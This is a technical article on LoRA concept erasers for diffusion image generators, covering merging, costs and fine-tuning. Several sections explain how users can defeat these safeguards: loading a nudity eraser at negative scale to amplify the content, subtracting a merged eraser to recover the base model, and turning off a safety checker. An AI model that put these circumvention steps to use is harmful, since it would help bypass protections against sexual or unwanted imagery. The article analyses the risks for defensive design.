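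Each edit took about 14 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is practical for a platform with a constant stream of uploads. In one test, editing a 3D-rendering style adapter on a community model reduced the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity from 63% to 2%. Chen and colleagues then merged the edited adapter with five popular LoRAs in turn, and the share stayed between 0% and 8%. Four of the five also sharply lowered the share when merged with the unedited adapter, so their results are weak evidence that the edit survives merging. The fifth, a tool for altering clothing, produced the 8%.

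LoRAShield protects the person who uploaded the adapter but not the host's eraser, because its edit covers only the concepts that the uploader named and stops working if a customer loads a different LoRA. A host could run a similar edit on every upload, using its own list of erased concepts, but it would still need to test the edited adapters with its eraser attached.

Chen and colleagues also used harmless LoRAs uploaded by other people to make rule-breaking pictures on Civitai's online generator, despite the platform's stated safeguards. Their two examples don't show how common this is or which safeguard failed.

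### Checking the picture, and who may turn the check off

Unlike any control on adapters, a check on the finished picture can catch the concept whether the eraser failed because of a clever prompt, a wrong selection or an upload. But the check needs a classifier that can recognise the concept, and painting styles are harder to recognise than many objects. Xiahou and colleagues found that the results of their Van Gogh classifier did not always match human judgement.

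On some services, the caller also controls a safety check. The sample request in fal's *FLUX 2 Lora* turns on a setting called "enable_safety_checker". Cloudflare's documentation for the Pruna model lists "disable_safety_checker", which is off by default, so the check normally runs. A host may run other checks that these settings don't affect. Still, a developer who can switch off the check is in much the same position as a home user who can remove an eraser, though the developer's customers are not.

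Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, divides this control by type of content. According to NVIDIA's 2025 model card for FLUX.1 Kontext, Black Forest Labs' API filters prompts, uploaded images and output images for the [pro] version of the model. Hive, an outside company, supplies the filters for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, and developers cannot adjust or remove them. Developers can adjust the filters for other categories, including gore, to suit their products. Black Forest Labs also looks for patterns of misuse and may ban developers who repeatedly and intentionally break its rules. This addresses persistent users, whom a low leak rate doesn't stop.

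These filters are separate from the model and not erasers, but a provider could divide control of its erasers in the same way. It could lock an eraser for a real person's likeness and let a museum's educational app turn off the one for Van Gogh. The provider would then have to make sure the museum's uploads couldn't weaken the locked eraser.

### What enforcement costs to run

Xiahou and colleagues timed three removable safeguards on SDXL-Turbo, which normally takes 0.68 seconds per picture. The safeguards, none of which is a LoRA eraser, differ widely in how much time they add.

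| Safeguard | What it does during generation | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Adjusts the encoding of the prompt | 14.4% |
| SAEUron | Suppresses selected features inside the network | 73.3% |
| TraSCE | Steers the denoising process | 125.8% |

*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* examines a production service where loading an adapter took 4.4 seconds on average. Requests took 23.6 seconds without an adapter and 39.2 seconds with one. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of pictures people make with adapters, but the study attributes the main overhead to loading the first adapter and merging it into the weights.

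A provider that uses the same eraser for every request can avoid most of this by loading it once and leaving it in place. Choosing erasers for each prompt does less damage to unrelated pictures, but it is harder to run efficiently and adds a selection step that can fail. The software may have to swap files between requests, and averaging the predictions of several erasers, as DYME does, requires extra runs of the network at every step.

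## Sign-flipped erasers that strengthen the concept

People who run an eraser at home can also flip its sign by loading it at a negative scale, which subtracts its change from the base model. This tends to strengthen the concept. An eraser's weights must encode the direction of Van Gogh's style to push the model away from it, so subtracting those weights pushes the model towards that style.

### Why subtraction strengthens the concept

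The size of the effect follows from the SPM's training goal. Let u be the base model's noise estimate for the surrogate, which is usually the empty prompt, and let u + d be its estimate for "Van Gogh". The gap d is whatever the painter's name adds. Training moves the estimate for "Van Gogh" from u + d to u − ηd, so the eraser has to supply this change:

(u − ηd) − (u + d) = −(1 + η)d

Now suppose that the estimate changes in proportion to the scale s. This is a first-order approximation, like treating a short stretch of a curve as a straight line. It gives

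estimate at scale s ≈ u + (1 − s(1 + η)) · d

The coefficient of d is the strength of the pull towards the concept, and it equals 1 in the base model. At scale −1 the estimate becomes u + (2 + η)d, so with the usual η = 1 the pull triples. In the earlier example, one entry of the estimate was 0.3 for the empty prompt and 0.8 for "Van Gogh", so d = 0.5. The eraser lowers that entry to −0.2, and the flipped eraser raises it to 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.8.

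| η used in training | Pull at scale 1 | Pull at scale 0 | Pull at scale −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 5 |

According to this formula, raising η to make an eraser more thorough also makes the flipped version stronger, though the real increase is probably smaller than the formula predicts. When Lyu and colleagues raised η from 0.5 to 10 for a Snoopy eraser, 1 + η grew more than sevenfold, but Snoopy's CLIP score fell only from 57.49 to 50.59, compared with 74.43 for the base model. Training may not fully reach the target set by a high η, or the score may stop falling once Snoopy no longer appears in the images. These tests didn't include negative scales.

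The derivation also covers ESD and the later erasers that share its loss. Ziv and Sharif write that loss for models that predict a velocity, but the algebra is the same. Other erasers have different goals. *MACE* (2024), for example, trains LoRAs to weaken the network's attention to the words that name the concept. Subtracting one of these LoRAs would presumably strengthen that attention, but there is no reason to expect a factor of three.

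When the surrogate is the empty prompt, d is also the difference that classifier-free guidance multiplies by ω. If the flipped eraser does not change the empty-prompt estimate u, the guided estimate for the prompt "Van Gogh" becomes u + ω·3d. A user could get the same result, to first order, by tripling the guidance strength, for example from the 7.5 that Lyu and colleagues used to 22.5. The two methods differ on longer prompts, such as a request for a harbour in Van Gogh's style. Stronger guidance exaggerates both the harbour and the style, whereas a flipped eraser mainly exaggerates the style.

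The single-layer example shows the same reversal. The eraser contributed (−1.8, 0) at scale 1, so it contributes (1.8, 0) at scale −1.

| Scale | Eraser's contribution | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.8, 0) | (0.2, 1) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| −1 | (1.8, 0) | (3.8, 1) |

The style entry is 1.9 times its original value, not three times, because this eraser removes only 90% of the style from the layer and so adds 90% when flipped. The factor of three applies to the noise estimate, which training at η = 1 moves past the surrogate.

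A flipped eraser could bring out a concept that nobody requested if the input contains a trace of it. Suppose a prompt for a night sky, with no painter named, produces a faint trace of Van Gogh's style, so that the input is (0.1, 1). The base layer outputs (0.2, 1), and the flipped eraser raises this to (0.38, 1). Three such layers in a row would make the trace nearly seven times as strong as in the base model, and the network runs again at every denoising step. An input without any Van Gogh in it, (0, 1), still comes out as (0, 1).

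Anchoring should reduce this risk because it trains the eraser to leave other prompts alone at scale 1. To first order, an eraser that has almost no effect on a prompt at scale 1 should also have almost none at scale −1. ESD's loss doesn't include anchoring, so a LoRA trained with that loss alone has more side effects to reverse. Anchoring also gives little protection to prompts close to the target, because training rarely samples them.

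### Earlier work on subtracting trained changes

Researchers had already used subtraction to remove unwanted behaviour. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained a model further on some task and took the difference between its new weights and its old ones:

τ = θ_trained − θ_original

The task vector τ is the trained model's weights minus the original weights, so adding it to the original weights reproduces the trained model. Subtracting it, usually after scaling it by a factor chosen on separate test data, should make the model worse at the task. The matrix BA in a LoRA is a task vector for a single weight matrix.

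Ilharco and colleagues wanted to make the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic. They first made it more toxic by training it on online comments with high toxicity scores, then computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model. They generated a thousand texts with each version and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text well.

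| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector, which served as a control, had no visible effect, so the improvement came from the direction of the change and not from disturbing the weights. The method also worked on image classifiers. Across eight tasks, subtracting the matching task vector lowered the largest model's average accuracy from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on a general test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

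An eraser's developer trains a change that suppresses the concept, so subtracting that change should bring out more of it. The GPT-2 figures also suggest that adding and subtracting a change can have very unequal effects. Adding the toxic vector raised the rate of toxic output by 52 percentage points, but subtracting it could lower the rate by at most 4.8 points, because the rate started at 4.8%. Similarly, if a base model shows an unwanted concept in 5% of ordinary pictures, an eraser can lower that rate by at most 5 points, but a flipped eraser could raise it by up to 95.

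### What happened with a nudity eraser

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, trained a LoRA version of ESD to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then subtracted it from the original model to find out what it had learned. They gave the original and altered models the same starting noise and the same prompt, which was mildly suggestive but did not ask for nudity. The altered model produced nudity anyway, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the eraser had mainly encoded the suppression of that concept.

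They describe the result as what happens when the safety LoRA is removed, which understates it. Removing the LoRA gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 as released, which is the model they compare against. The difference between the two sets of pictures therefore comes from subtracting the LoRA's weights from that model.

The evidence is still thin. Kim and colleagues show sample pictures, which they say they did not cherry-pick, but do not report how often the effect occurs. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also produces some nudity for prompts with no sexual content. In another of their tests, a detector flagged exposed body parts in 14% of the model's pictures for such prompts, although the detector sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for body parts. Given that base rate, a few samples from one prompt can show that the flip has an effect but not how large it is. Kim and colleagues also did not run the kind of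 control that Ilharco and colleagues used for their task vectors, which here would mean subtracting a random LoRA of the same size.

Nobody seems to have since published a measurement of how often a flipped eraser brings out its concept. p1atdev's pictures from a flipped Van Gogh eraser are also samples. This would be easy to measure for a painting style. Researchers could generate a few thousand pictures from prompts that name no painter, at scales of 0 and −1, and use a classifier to count the ones that resemble Van Gogh.

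### Sliders, which people flip on purpose

Image software accepts negative scales because some adapters need them. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, built LoRAs that adjust a property such as a person's age or the weather. A positive scale moves the picture one way and a negative scale moves it the other way. The training goal for a slider is

goal = ε(c_t) + η · (ε(c₊) − ε(c₋))

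Here c_t is the subject, such as a person, and c₊ and c₋ are the two ends of the range, such as "old" and "young". An eraser is a special case of a slider. If both c_t and c₋ are "Van Gogh", c₊ is the empty prompt and the slider's strength is 1 + η, the goal becomes u + d − (1 + η)d = u − ηd, which is the eraser's goal. A Van Gogh eraser is in effect a slider between Van Gogh and no particular style, and people normally use only one end of it.

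Gandikota and colleagues also note that raising a slider's scale has the same effect as retraining it with a larger η. This matches the formula for the pull, in which an eraser trained at η = 1 and loaded at scale 2 has a pull of 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, the same as one trained at η = 3 and loaded at scale 1.

Some sliders learn both directions during training. When Gandikota and colleagues trained sliders on pairs of pictures, such as faces with small and large eyes, they applied the LoRA at a negative scale for one picture and at a positive scale for the other:

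‖ε₋(x^A) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(x^B) − ε‖²

Here ε₋ and ε₊ are the estimates at negative and positive scale, x^A and x^B are noisy versions of the two pictures, and ε is the noise that was added. The formula for text-based sliders has no separate term for negative scales, but the sample pictures at those scales show the opposite effect. This is modest evidence that an adapter trained in one direction, as erasers are, will often have the opposite effect at a negative scale.

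Gandikota and colleagues trained a "repair" slider to fix warped bodies and misplaced objects. In 80.39% of image pairs, most participants found the repaired picture more realistic than the original. At a negative scale, the same slider made the distortions worse.

*UnGuide* (2025) mixes the predictions of a base model and an eraser in a way that resembles a sign flip. The weight w on the base model depends on the prompt. On harmless prompts, w is at least 1 and the eraser serves as a corrective guide. If the two weights add up to 1, any w above 1 gives the eraser a negative weight, so the software moves slightly away from the eraser's prediction to improve the picture.

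Software that refused negative scales would break a popular kind of adapter that relies on them. It also would not prevent sign flips, because anyone who can edit the file can reverse the signs in B and load the result at scale 1. This is another reason a host's limits on scale are weak protection.

### When the approximation fails

Within a single layer, the output of a LoRA changes in exact proportion to its scale. The noise estimate doesn't, because it passes through many layers with nonlinear steps between them. A second-order approximation shows what the simple formula leaves out. Let f(s) be the estimate at scale s, and write

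f(s) ≈ f(0) + g·s + ½h·s²

where g is the slope and h the curvature. Training fixes only the result at scale 1, where g + ½h has to equal −(1 + η)d. Substituting this into the formula for s = −1 gives

f(−1) ≈ u + (2 + η)d + h

The curvature h is an error in the prediction for the flipped eraser, and nothing in the eraser's training limits it. If h were −0.4 in the earlier example, the entry would be 1.4 instead of 1.8. A large enough h could cancel the amplification or produce a picture unrelated to Van Gogh.

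*LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with adapters that switch lamps on and off in pictures of rooms. The researchers ran the "on" adapter at both s and −s during training and used the difference between the two results to isolate its direction, which cancels the curvature term. They still trained a separate adapter for switching lamps off. A bright lamp hides shadows and colours that the model has to reconstruct when the light goes out, and reversing the "on" adapter doesn't teach it how. Erasing and restoring a painting style may be unequal in a similar way. Flipping the eraser exaggerates whatever the model associates with Van Gogh's name, which may not produce a better imitation of his style.

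A slider's effect doesn't always increase steadily with its scale, even within the slider's normal range. Chen, Wei and Yin (2026), in *Measured Sliders*, tested one of Gandikota and colleagues' sliders for the direction of light on 553 prompts at five scales each. They measured the difference in brightness between the right and left halves of each picture. This difference rose more or less steadily with the scale for only 33.5% of the prompts, compared with 98.9% for their own slider, which they trained in both directions against that measurement. The direction of light is hard to describe in words, so sliders for a famous painter may behave better, but the result is a reason not to read too much into a scale of −1.

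Larger negative scales make the formula less reliable. At s = −3 and η = 1, it gives a pull of 7, far outside the base model's training range. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) report in *FreeSliders* that equal steps in scale produce unequal changes in the picture, and that it is unclear at what scale a concept reaches its limit. Past some point the picture itself breaks down. Kim and colleagues saw this when they trained erasers for artists' styles at too high a learning rate and the model produced meaningless geometric patterns.

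Erasers also differ in how much of their intended change they make at a scale of 1. *SACE* (2026) adapts several erasing methods to a generator that builds pictures at increasing resolution, and looks for the scale at which each method erases best before image quality collapses. For Van Gogh's style, the best scales ranged from 1 to 4. An eraser that needs a scale of 3 to make its full intended change makes only about a third of it at scale 1, so flipping it to −1 would raise the pull to about 1.7, assuming η = 1.

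Some adapters have a nonlinear step between their two matrices, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying such an adapter's output by −1 still reverses its effect on that layer, but reversing the signs of all its weights might not. Suppose the first matrix turns the Van Gogh input into 1, and the second turns this 1 into −1.8. With the signs of all the weights reversed, the first matrix gives −1, the nonlinear step replaces it with 0, and the adapter contributes nothing. The layer then gives the base model's output of (2, 1), instead of the (3.8, 1) that reversing the adapter's output would give. An ordinary LoRA has no nonlinear step, so reversing the signs of both matrices leaves their product, and therefore the erasure, unchanged.

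An SPM's gate limits a flipped eraser in a more useful way. A prompt with little connection to Van Gogh barely activates the eraser at either sign, so his style shouldn't appear when the user hasn't asked for it. If the prompt names him, the flip has its full effect, or twice that if the user has doubled the gate's value, as Lyu and colleagues recommend for styles. In the single-layer example, a flipped eraser with a gate of 2 would produce (5.6, 1). Someone who loads the SPM as an ordinary LoRA loses the gate's protection.

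*UnHype* (2026) makes the gate harder to separate from the eraser. Like *HyperErase*, it generates the eraser's weights for each prompt, so there is no fixed file to load elsewhere. For safe prompts the weights are close to zero, so flipping their signs has almost no effect. A user who runs the whole system could still save the weights generated for "Van Gogh", flip their signs, and apply them to other prompts.

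### Does publishing an eraser publish an amplifier?

The derivation gives developers a reason to worry, because a published Van Gogh eraser can also be used to strengthen Van Gogh's style without any training. A public collection of erasers, such as the one Lyu and colleagues propose, would also be a collection of amplifiers sorted by unwanted concept.

How much this adds to what people can already do depends first on what the base model has learned. An SPM learns only from that model's predictions, so if the model has never learned a private person's face, d is close to zero and the flipped eraser has no likeness to strengthen. This reasoning doesn't extend to erasers trained on real photographs, because the erasers' weights might encode something about the people pictured. Developers should therefore never train an eraser for a private individual on pictures of her and then publish it.

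A flipped eraser is a minor convenience for someone who wants more Van Gogh, because users of a public base model have other ways to strengthen a concept. They can name it in the prompt or raise the guidance strength. LECO's training scripts offer "enhance" as an alternative to "erase". Ezra and colleagues apply the slider formula without an adapter, by running the unmodified model three times at each denoising step, once for the subject and once for each end of the range. An ordinary LoRA trained on pictures can go further than any of these methods, because it can add things that the base model never learned.

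A flipped eraser could matter more where the base model has learned a concept only weakly. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered sexual images out of its training data, but Lyu and colleagues found that this reduced inappropriate pictures by less than 30% compared with version 1.4. A model like this still retains some of the concept, so a flipped eraser might amplify it and undo part of the filtering's effect. Nobody appears to have tested how large this effect is, or how well a flipped eraser works on a model other than the one it was trained on.

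The way a flipped eraser can mislead unsuspecting users deserves more attention than the way it helps determined ones. Many interfaces have a negative prompt field, where users list what they don't want, so a newcomer could assume that a negative scale on a file named "Van Gogh" removes Van Gogh's style. If the file is an eraser, the negative scale strengthens that style instead. The same mistake with a nudity eraser could expose a family to more nudity than they would have seen without any safeguard. A developer can reduce this risk by stating the correct sign in the file's name and description, and by training with anchoring so that a flipped eraser has less effect on ordinary prompts.

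Safeguards that check only the prompt are also less effective when the model adds content the prompt didn't request. If a service let callers load a flipped eraser, a harmless prompt would pass the filter even if the resulting image contained the concept.

A provider that uses an eraser only on its own servers can avoid most of these problems by not publishing the file. Its customers lose nothing, and they can't upload a reversed copy to cancel the eraser. Developers who make erasers for home users have to release the file because it is their product. For a painting style on a public base model, the added risk is small enough that publishing is easy to defend. Publishing an eraser for sexual content is harder to defend. It benefits willing users, but a reversed copy could plausibly amplify the content, and the size of that effect is unknown.

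## Merging the eraser into the model's weights

A developer who publishes an eraser as a separate file lets users set its scale. The developer can instead merge the eraser into the base model and distribute only the merged model. Users then get a single set of altered weights, as they do with ESD, but the developer can still train the eraser as a small adapter before merging it.

### From two files to one

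The Diffusers documentation describes how to merge any LoRA. For a Van Gogh eraser, the steps are:

1. The developer loads the base model and the eraser.
2. The developer chooses the scale s, which has to happen now because the usual scale setting has no effect after merging.
3. For each matrix W that the eraser targets, the software computes s·BA and adds it to W.
4. The developer unloads the eraser, since the weights already contain its change.
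5. The developer saves the altered model and distributes it.

Hugging Face provides similar functions for newer generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image.

In the single-layer example, the product of the eraser's two vectors is the matrix diag(−1.8, 0). Merging at a scale of 1 gives

W' = diag(2, 1) + diag(−1.8, 0) = diag(0.2, 1)

The input (1, 1) now produces (0.2, 1), as it did with the eraser attached. Apart from small rounding differences, the merged model makes the same pictures as the base model with the eraser loaded. Merging therefore doesn't make the erasure more thorough, and a prompt that gets past the attached eraser will also get past the merged one.

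A developer who merges two erasers has to add their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the thin A matrices and B matrices separately, then multiplying the two sums, would also produce the terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither eraser learned. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) advises against merging the matrices separately because it can perform poorly.

### What merging ends and what it gives up

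Merging keeps users who want the eraser from losing it by accident. Activating a watercolour adapter can no longer switch off the Van Gogh eraser, because the eraser isn't on the list of adapters. Merging also covers users who wouldn't bother to find and load an eraser, since they get the erasure when they run the model normally. People who build new models on the merged one start with the eraser in place, although Kim and colleagues found that further training on harmless pictures can undo an erasure.

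Merging also removes the extra computation the eraser adds for each picture, because the merged matrix has the same shape as the original. Hu and colleagues list this lack of added delay among LoRA's advantages over earlier adapters. Merging twenty SPMs would remove the delay they add, but it would also remove their gates.

Merging does not stop other adapters from weakening the eraser, since their changes still add to the same weights. Blending models has a similar effect. Someone who averages the weights of the merged model and the base model gets

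½(W + BA) + ½W = W + ½BA

which is the base model with the eraser at half strength.

The main drawback of merging is that users can no longer switch the eraser off for legitimate uses. An art teacher could set a separate eraser's scale to 0 for a lesson on Van Gogh, but if the eraser were merged, she would need a different model. Software can sometimes undo a merge. Hugging Face's documentation for PEFT, a library for training and loading adapters, describes a way to merge that keeps what is needed to reverse it. Diffusers can undo a merge that involved only one LoRA, and otherwise the user has to reload the whole model. These commands are useful to a developer who has all the files, but not to a teacher who has only the merged model.

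Merging also makes it harder to update a single concept. A developer who improves one of twenty merged erasers has to rebuild the model and distribute it again. If the erasers are as small as SPMs, that download would be about 2,000 times as large as the improved eraser alone. Letting users choose which concepts to erase is even harder, because twenty erasers allow more than a million combinations (2²⁰) and each would need its own merged model.

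A merged eraser doesn't appear in the library's list of active adapters, so users depend on the developer to tell them about it. A user who doesn't know might load the same Van Gogh eraser again. In the single-layer example, this would push the style entry from 0.2 to −1.6, far past the point of removing the style, and could spoil the picture.

### Which erasers can become a fixed matrix

An ordinary LoRA can be merged because it works alongside the original matrix, with no nonlinear step in between, as *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) explains. The layer adds two products of the same input, so

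Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

For every input, W + BA gives the same output as applying W and BA separately and adding the results, so it can replace them permanently. The files that LECO produces and the LoRA version of ESD can both be merged this way.

An SPM with its gate cannot be merged into one fixed set of weights, because its layers compute (W + γ(p)·BA)x, where the gate γ depends on the prompt p. In the single-layer example, a prompt that names Van Gogh has a gate of 1 and needs the matrix diag(0.2, 1), while a prompt with a gate of 0.1 needs diag(1.82, 1). A hosted service could merge the right version for each request and undo the merge afterwards, but a single merged file can hold only one of these matrices. A developer who wants one file has to fix the gate at a constant value. Fixing it at 1 turns the SPM into an ordinary LoRA, which affects other concepts more than the gated SPM does.

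*Gaussian Core LoRA* has the same limitation, because both the strength and the direction of its update depend on the prompt. Its appendix shows that, if the loss is the squared error, the best fixed replacement is the average of the updates that the different prompts need, and the remaining error is their variance. Suppose half of the prompts about Van Gogh need the style entry lowered by 1.8 and the other half need it lowered by 0.6. The best fixed value is 1.2, which erases too little for the first half and too much for the second.

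The paper's tests suggest that adapting the eraser to the prompt matters more for varied concepts. With a standard LoRA, a classifier judged 4.8% of pictures unsafe for prompts about sexual content and 15.3% for prompts about violence. With the prompt-dependent version, the figures were 0.0% and 5.5%. A single painter's style is probably less varied than violence, so a fixed eraser for Van Gogh may lose less effectiveness.

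Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, built an eraser that cannot become a fixed matrix even for one picture. At each chosen layer, it changes the network's features h to

h + q(t) · γ(h) · A(h)

Here A is the adapter, γ is a gate that opens when the current features resemble the unwanted concept, and q changes with the denoising step t. The right correction therefore varies as the image forms.

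Even with both controls held constant, the adapter's nonlinear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, would prevent merging. If an input of 1 produces a correction of −1.8, an input of −1 may produce none. A fixed matrix would have to produce +1.8 for that second input, because changing the sign of a matrix's input always changes the sign of its output.

Gong and colleagues also tested the eraser without the gate that responds to features. In their nudity test, it removed all detected nudity with or without the gate. But without the gate, pictures of other things drifted further from the originals, with an FID of 27.50 compared with 19.27.

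A developer could still put a gated eraser in the same file as the base model and supply software that runs them together. This would keep users from leaving the eraser out by accident, but the base model's weights would remain intact, so anyone able to edit the software could skip the eraser. Running the eraser would also still take extra computation.

### MACE and TRACE

Adding many erasers together can damage the model even when each works well alone. *MACE* avoids simple addition by calculating a new matrix that imitates all the erasers at once. It erases up to 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion in three stages:

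1. It edits the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh", even the encoding of "harbour" may contain traces of the painter. The edit makes the surrounding words behave as if the prompt had named something generic instead.
2. It trains a separate LoRA for each concept, which weakens the network's attention to the concept's name in the parts of the picture where the concept appears.
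3. It combines the LoRAs into one set of matrices.

For the last stage, MACE looks for the matrix W* that minimises

Σ ‖W*e − (W₀ + ΔW_i)e‖² + λ Σ ‖W*p − Wp‖²

W is the original matrix, W₀ is the matrix after the first stage, and ΔW_i is the change made by the LoRA for concept i. The first sum runs over the concepts and the encodings e of the words that name them. It pushes W* to process each name as that concept's own eraser would. The second sum runs over encodings p of other words and pushes W* to process them as the original model did. λ sets the strength of the second sum. The problem can be solved exactly, so this stage needs no further training.

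The MACE paper tested the stages by erasing 100 celebrities from the model and keeping 100 others. A detector then checked whether each generated image showed the person named in its prompt.

| Version | Erased people recognised | Other people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| First stage only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| LoRAs combined by weighted sum | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| LoRAs combined by the formula above | 18.70% | 61.78% |
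| Same formula, LoRAs trained mainly on late steps | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The weighted sum removed the targets almost completely but also ruined most of the other faces. This damage is surprising because the sum's weights add up to 1, so equal weights would leave each LoRA at only a hundredth of its strength. Perhaps the LoRAs all learned to suppress famous faces in general, and averaging preserved what they had in common.

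The last row shows another way to be selective without a gate. Early denoising steps determine a picture's rough layout, and later ones determine whose face appears in it. MACE concentrates training on the later steps, so erasing Bill Clinton does less damage to images of Bill Murray. Because this selectivity comes from training, the result still fits into fixed matrices. GRACE controls timing during generation, so it can't be merged into the weights.

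MACE also erased painting styles with little effect on other artists' styles. After it erased 100 artists, the average CLIP score for their styles fell from 29.63 to 22.59, while the score for 100 other artists fell only from 28.90 to 28.58. ESD-u lowered the erased artists' score further, to 19.66, but it also lowered the other artists' score to 19.55.

MACE's final matrix is a compromise among all the erasers rather than the original matrix plus a separate change for each one, so subtracting the Van Gogh LoRA would not cleanly restore the model's ability to imitate Van Gogh. To replace one eraser, a developer has to repeat the last stage with the new eraser and all the others, which is quick but requires keeping the other erasers' files.

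Like MACE, *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) first edits the cross-attention matrices to try to make the concept's name have the same effect as a neutral word. It then freezes the edited model and trains a small LoRA for each concept. Carter notes that users can turn the LoRAs on and off, or merge them to produce a standalone model. He merged them for his tests because the methods he compared against also produce standalone models. In those tests, a classifier found no trace of the artist's style in 95% of TRACE's pictures, compared with 88% of MACE's.

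Switching off TRACE's LoRA doesn't bring back the original model, because the first edit remains. Suppose that edit lowers the style entry in the single-layer example from 2 to 1, and the LoRA lowers it from 1 to 0.2. A user who turns the LoRA off gets (1, 1) instead of the original (2, 1). Carter found that the first edit often works for simple prompts but can fail for complex ones, so this user would get a partly erased model. This design could suit a developer who wants a minimum level of erasure that users can strengthen. It would be less suitable for the art teacher, who needs the style back in full.

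### When a user can undo the merge

Whether merging stops a determined user depends mostly on which other files are public. The merged matrix is W' = W + s·BA, where W is the base matrix, BA is the eraser and s is its scale. Anyone who knows s and has two of the three matrices can calculate the third.

| Base model | Eraser file | Easiest way back to the original | What merging provides |
|---|---|---|---|
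| Public | Public | Download the base model | A default |
| Public | Private | Download the base model | A default |
| Private | Public | Subtract the eraser | Very little resistance |
| Private | Private | No simple subtraction | A real barrier |

When the base model and the eraser are both public, a user who wants Van Gogh's style can ignore the merged model and download the base, as with ESD's edits to Stable Diffusion. Merging still changes what people get by default, which can reduce both accidents and casual misuse. It works best when a popular app comes with the merged model. If a website offers the merged and original models side by side, choosing between them takes no more effort than deciding whether to load an eraser.

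**Public base, private eraser.** The base is just as easy to download in this case, and keeping the eraser file private achieves less than a developer might expect. Subtracting the base from the merged model reveals the eraser:

diag(0.2, 1) − diag(2, 1) = diag(−1.8, 0)

Anyone could load the recovered eraser at a negative scale to strengthen the concept. A developer who withholds an eraser to prevent this should therefore not merge it into a public base model and release the result.

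The base model's weights may be private while the eraser is public. This could happen if a developer first offers the eraser as an optional file for a hosted model and later releases only a merged version. A user can undo the merge by loading the public eraser at a scale of −1, which returns the style entry from 0.2 to 2. A scale of −2 would raise it to 3.8, the same result as loading the eraser at −1 on the original model. The user has to know or guess the scale the developer used, but a rough guess may be enough. If the developer merged at 1 and the user subtracts at 0.9, the entry rises to 1.82.

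Rounding makes the recovery slightly inexact. Developers often store weights in 16-bit formats, and saving the merged model rounds each weight to the nearest value the format can hold. The error is at most about 0.05% of a typical weight in float16 and about 0.4% in bfloat16. Image generators already run well with weights rounded this coarsely, so the error is unlikely to stop the recovered model from imitating Van Gogh's style. Subtraction works less well on a MACE model, whose final matrices are not simple sums.

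If the developer keeps both the base weights and the eraser private, the merged matrix alone doesn't reveal what the developer added. An entry of 0.2 could be 2 − 1.8, 1 − 0.8, or a weight that no eraser changed. To recover the concept, the user has to do further work, such as searching for inputs that still produce it or training the model on pictures of it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that a few LoRA fine-tuned versions of a model can often be enough to recover its original weights, which is a reason to release one merged version instead of several.

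Merging is thus a real barrier only when the developer trained the base model and has never released it. Even then, its strength depends on how thorough the erasure was, since the merged weights may still contain much of the base model's information about the concept. The developer also has to keep both the base model and the eraser secret for as long as the merged model is in use. If the base model leaks, users who want Van Gogh can switch to the leaked copy, and the developer cannot take it back.

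## Fine-tuning with the eraser merged, attached or set aside

Many people who download an image generator fine-tune it, training it further on a small set of their own pictures, such as photographs of a pet or drawings in a style they like. Fine-tuning can undo an erasure even when the new pictures are harmless. *The Illusion of Unlearning* found that erased concepts returned after fine-tuning with general or unrelated prompts. A user who fine-tunes a model only to draw cartoons may therefore also bring back nudity or Van Gogh's style.

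Someone who starts from a merged model has to train on top of the erasure. If the eraser is a separate file, the user can either leave it attached during training or remove it, train a new adapter on the base model alone, and reattach the eraser afterwards. Kim and colleagues call this last approach Modular LoRA and measured how much difference it makes.

### Three sets of harmless cartoons

Kim and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two methods, ESD and SDD, applying each once to the model's own weights and once as a separate LoRA. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name as an empty prompt, which is the SPM's training goal with η set to 0.

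Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the erased models on three sets of cartoon-style pictures. The Pokémon set contains no humans, the Naruto set contains characters from the Japanese comic, and the third set contains 1,000 illustrations from Danbooru, an image-sharing site. None of the pictures shows nudity, although some from Danbooru are mildly suggestive. After fine-tuning, they generated pictures from four groups of prompts, two explicit and two ambiguous, and used a detector to count the pictures with exposed body parts.

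| Eraser during fine-tuning | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| ESD in the model's weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% | 27.4% |
| ESD as a LoRA, attached | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% | 17.1% |
| ESD as a LoRA, set aside and put back | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| SDD in the model's weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% | 24.8% |
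| SDD as a LoRA, attached | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
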